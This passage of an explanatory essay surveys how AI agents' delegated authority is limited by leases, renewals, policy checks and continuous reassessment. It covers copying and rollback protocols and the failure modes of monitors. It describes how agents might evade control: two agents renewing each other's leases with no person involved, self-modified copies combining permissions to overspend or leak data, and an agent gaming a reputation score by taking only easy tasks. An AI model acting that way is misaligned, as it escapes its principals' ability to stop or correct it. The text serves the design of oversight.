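Renewal by another agent shows little more. The heartbeats in Deochake's protocol show only that the parent agent is running. If software keeps the parent running and the parent keeps issuing credentials, the parent's helpers can also run indefinitely. Two agents with permission to renew each other's leases could keep running with no person involved.

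### When the principal is absent

Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, uses the term "ghost execution" for actions taken with credentials that still work after their purpose has ended. The draft separates how long a credential lasts from how long its task lasts. When software automatically refreshes a token, it does not renew anyone's approval of the task the token serves.

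Bucci proposes that a system should consider, when an agent acts, whether the principal can still direct or stop it. The draft distinguishes five states:

| State of the principal | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Do only what the principal approved in advance for this state, and hold any new instructions |
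| Unresponsive | Continue under earlier instructions, with authority passing to a representative named in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under a legal representative, following the principal's earlier wishes |

It is hard to determine which state applies. A principal who doesn't answer may be dead, in hospital or on a long flight, and the system can't tell which from the lack of a reply. The Storage Tank server had the same difficulty with client A. Bucci suggests signs such as whether the principal responds and whether their behaviour has changed, but leaves open who should have the authority to decide.

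A lease that only the principal can renew avoids this question. If the principal doesn't renew it within, say, 30 days, the agent stops, and nobody has to find out why the principal didn't renew. The drawback is that the agent also stops when the principal is on a long holiday.

Stopping can also do harm. Suppose an agent pays an elderly man's rent and electricity, and a stroke leaves him unable to renew its lease. The lease expires as intended, and his bills go unpaid. For a task like this, he should name someone in advance who can renew the lease in his place, much as authority passes to a representative in Bucci's fourth state. Bucci also accepts that some systems, such as those for emergency access, should keep running when they cannot confirm their authority, but only if their designers have explicitly justified it.

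### What each kind of renewal establishes

A system can also renew an agent's authority by checking it against the principal's current rules. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, a design for agents that run on a schedule with nobody present. The owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent and sets its maximum permissions, how often it runs and a final expiry date. The agent cannot act on this delegation alone. Before each run, software fetches the owner's latest rules and issues a short-lived credential tied to that version.

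If the owner lowers a spending limit on Tuesday afternoon, Tuesday night's run uses the new limit, and nobody has to approve it. But if the owner dies on Monday, Tuesday's run still goes ahead under the old rules, as do later runs until the standing delegation expires. The paper describes how to test AgentBound but does not yet report results.

| What renews the lease | What a renewal establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
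|---|---|---|---|
| A process | The renewer is running and can reach the grantor | Whether anyone still wants the agent to act | A few messages |
| A policy check | The authority fits the principal's current written rules | Whether the principal is still there, and whether the rules are what they now want | Somebody has to keep the rules up to date |
| A person | Somebody approved the renewal at that time | Whether they understood it, and whether they still had the right to approve it | Their attention, and delays when they are away |

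A person's approval is the best evidence of the three, but it becomes weaker evidence if the system asks too often. If 20 agents each need renewal every hour, one supervisor gets 160 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every three minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too few requests leave outdated authority in place, while too many cause fatigue and lead people to give broad "remember my approval" grants. Once the supervisor gives such a grant, renewal is automatic again.

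The grantor can use all three together. For example, software could renew a 60-second lease within a one-day grant that depends on a policy check, itself within a 30-day delegation that only the principal can renew. If no grant can outlast the one above it, another agent can take over about a minute after a crash, a rule change takes effect within a day, and the agent's authority ends at most 30 days after the principal dies.

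### One lease and two copies of the agent

A lease is designed for a single holder, but software can copy an agent, restore it from a saved state or give it a new model. A fencing token doesn't help with copies. If two copies both carry epoch 7, the resource accepts requests from both because neither token is older.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines agents that edit their own code. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and run as a single process. It produces two improved versions of itself, and a checker approves them because both stay within the original agent's limits. Together, the two versions can spend 200 units and run as two processes. The same problem can arise without a budget. If one version keeps permission to read confidential data and the other keeps permission to send messages outside the company, together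 they can leak data that neither could leak alone.

In their protocol, each version of an agent is a separate holder, called a generation:

1. **Identity.** A generation gets a new number, tied to its code, its model settings, its memory rules and its one parent. Changing the model therefore creates a new generation, even if the agent keeps its name. A new version cannot supply its own evidence that it is fit to take over.
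2. **Replacement.** One database transaction ends the old generation's authority and starts the new one's. If these were two separate steps, a crash between them could leave both active.
3. **Copying.** The parent's authority ends, and its copies divide whatever it had left.
4. **Rollback.** An earlier version that someone restores counts as a new generation, even if every byte is the same. It does not get back anything the agent has already spent.
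5. **Revocation.** Cutting off a generation also cuts off all its descendants. If one of them is offline at the time, the service refuses its next action.

PaxosLease likewise treats a restarted computer as a new owner. For budgets, the protocol requires that

spent by all generations + remaining budgets of active generations ≤ original grant

Suppose an agent with a grant of 100 units spends 30 and then splits into two copies. They can share the remaining 70, for example as 45 and 25. If the first copy spends 10 and its operator then restores an earlier version of it, the restored version can have at most 35. The total is then 40 spent plus 35 and 25 remaining, which is 100.

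Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol preserves these limits, provided that every action passes through the service that checks the limits and that the service's records are complete and authentic. Their software made the expected decision in all 32 test cases with each of two ways of passing messages. However, the prototype does not verify who is calling it, and the protocol does not determine whether a changed agent will behave like its predecessor.

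*ACRFence* (2026) shows what can happen when an agent resumes from a saved state without such rules. In one scenario, an agent crashes after making a payment, and its software restores it to a point before the payment. The agent then pays again with a new reference number, so the payment service doesn't recognize the repeat. Restored agents repeated an irreversible action in all 10 trials, compared with none of the 10 trials without saved states.

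In another scenario, an employee restores an agent to its state just after it received an approval and uses that approval again. This worked in both attempts when the service checked the approval token but kept no record of its own of used tokens. When the service kept such a record, it rejected every reuse. An expiry time would not have prevented reuse while the token was still valid.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, handles copies made from a saved state more cautiously. It gives them new identities and drops permissions that are expired, revoked, or limited to a certain number of uses. A restored agent may still misjudge the time, because the latest timestamp in its transcript could be hours old.

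### Fixed expiry or continuous reassessment?

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies leases to an agent's authority. Every permission has a time limit that delegation cannot extend, and the system removes expired permissions. If an agent needs authority for longer, a controller renews it at intervals, and each renewal appears in the audit record. Without renewal, the authority ends even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. This protection depends on how carefully renewals are granted, though, and the controller could be another program that renews automatically.

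A fixed term also doesn't adjust to what happens before it ends. An agent may finish its task in five minutes and keep its authority for the rest of the day, or lose its authority halfway through a long job. Shorter terms leave less authority in place after a task is done, but they interrupt more long jobs. They also require more renewals, and if a person has to approve them, that person can tire and start approving out of habit. This seems the most serious objection to fixed expiry, because shortening the term to make the system more responsive weakens the human judgment the system depends on.

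*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes continuous reassessment instead. Under this Google DeepMind framework, an agent keeps its access only while it meets certain measures of trust. If its reputation score drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels its credentials and those of agents further down the delegation chain. Agents can have standing permissions for routine, reversible work. Agents doing high-stakes work get access only for the immediate task, sometimes with human approval.

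*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) links an agent's authority to the evidence behind it. Suppose tests have shown that a trading agent is safe in normal markets, and the agent queues an order under epoch 41. A market disruption then makes those tests inapplicable. The system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to epoch 42, so the service rejects the queued order, although neither the agent nor the written policy has changed. New evidence can restore the authority, up to a ceiling the principal has set. If the agent itself changes, it does not keep its old authority just because its identity is the same. Shajari tested the design only with simulated trading.

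Continuous reassessment requires somebody or something to detect that authority should end, a requirement that leases avoid. If the monitor crashes, loses contact or misses the fault, the agent may continue to act. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They also warn that a central coordinator is a single point of failure, and that automatic reassignment could pass a task back and forth between barely qualified agents. Permissions tied to a fluctuating score might similarly switch on and off. A reputation score measures the agent and not its principal, so an agent could keep an excellent score while working for someone who had died.

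The two approaches are compatible if reassessment can end a lease early but cannot extend it. Suppose a principal approves an agent for 30 days and the agent's monitor fails on day 3. The agent might misuse its authority for 27 more days, but it would still need the principal's approval to continue after that. For payments and other irreversible actions, 27 days is probably too long, so the principal would have to renew its approval more often and accept more interruptions.
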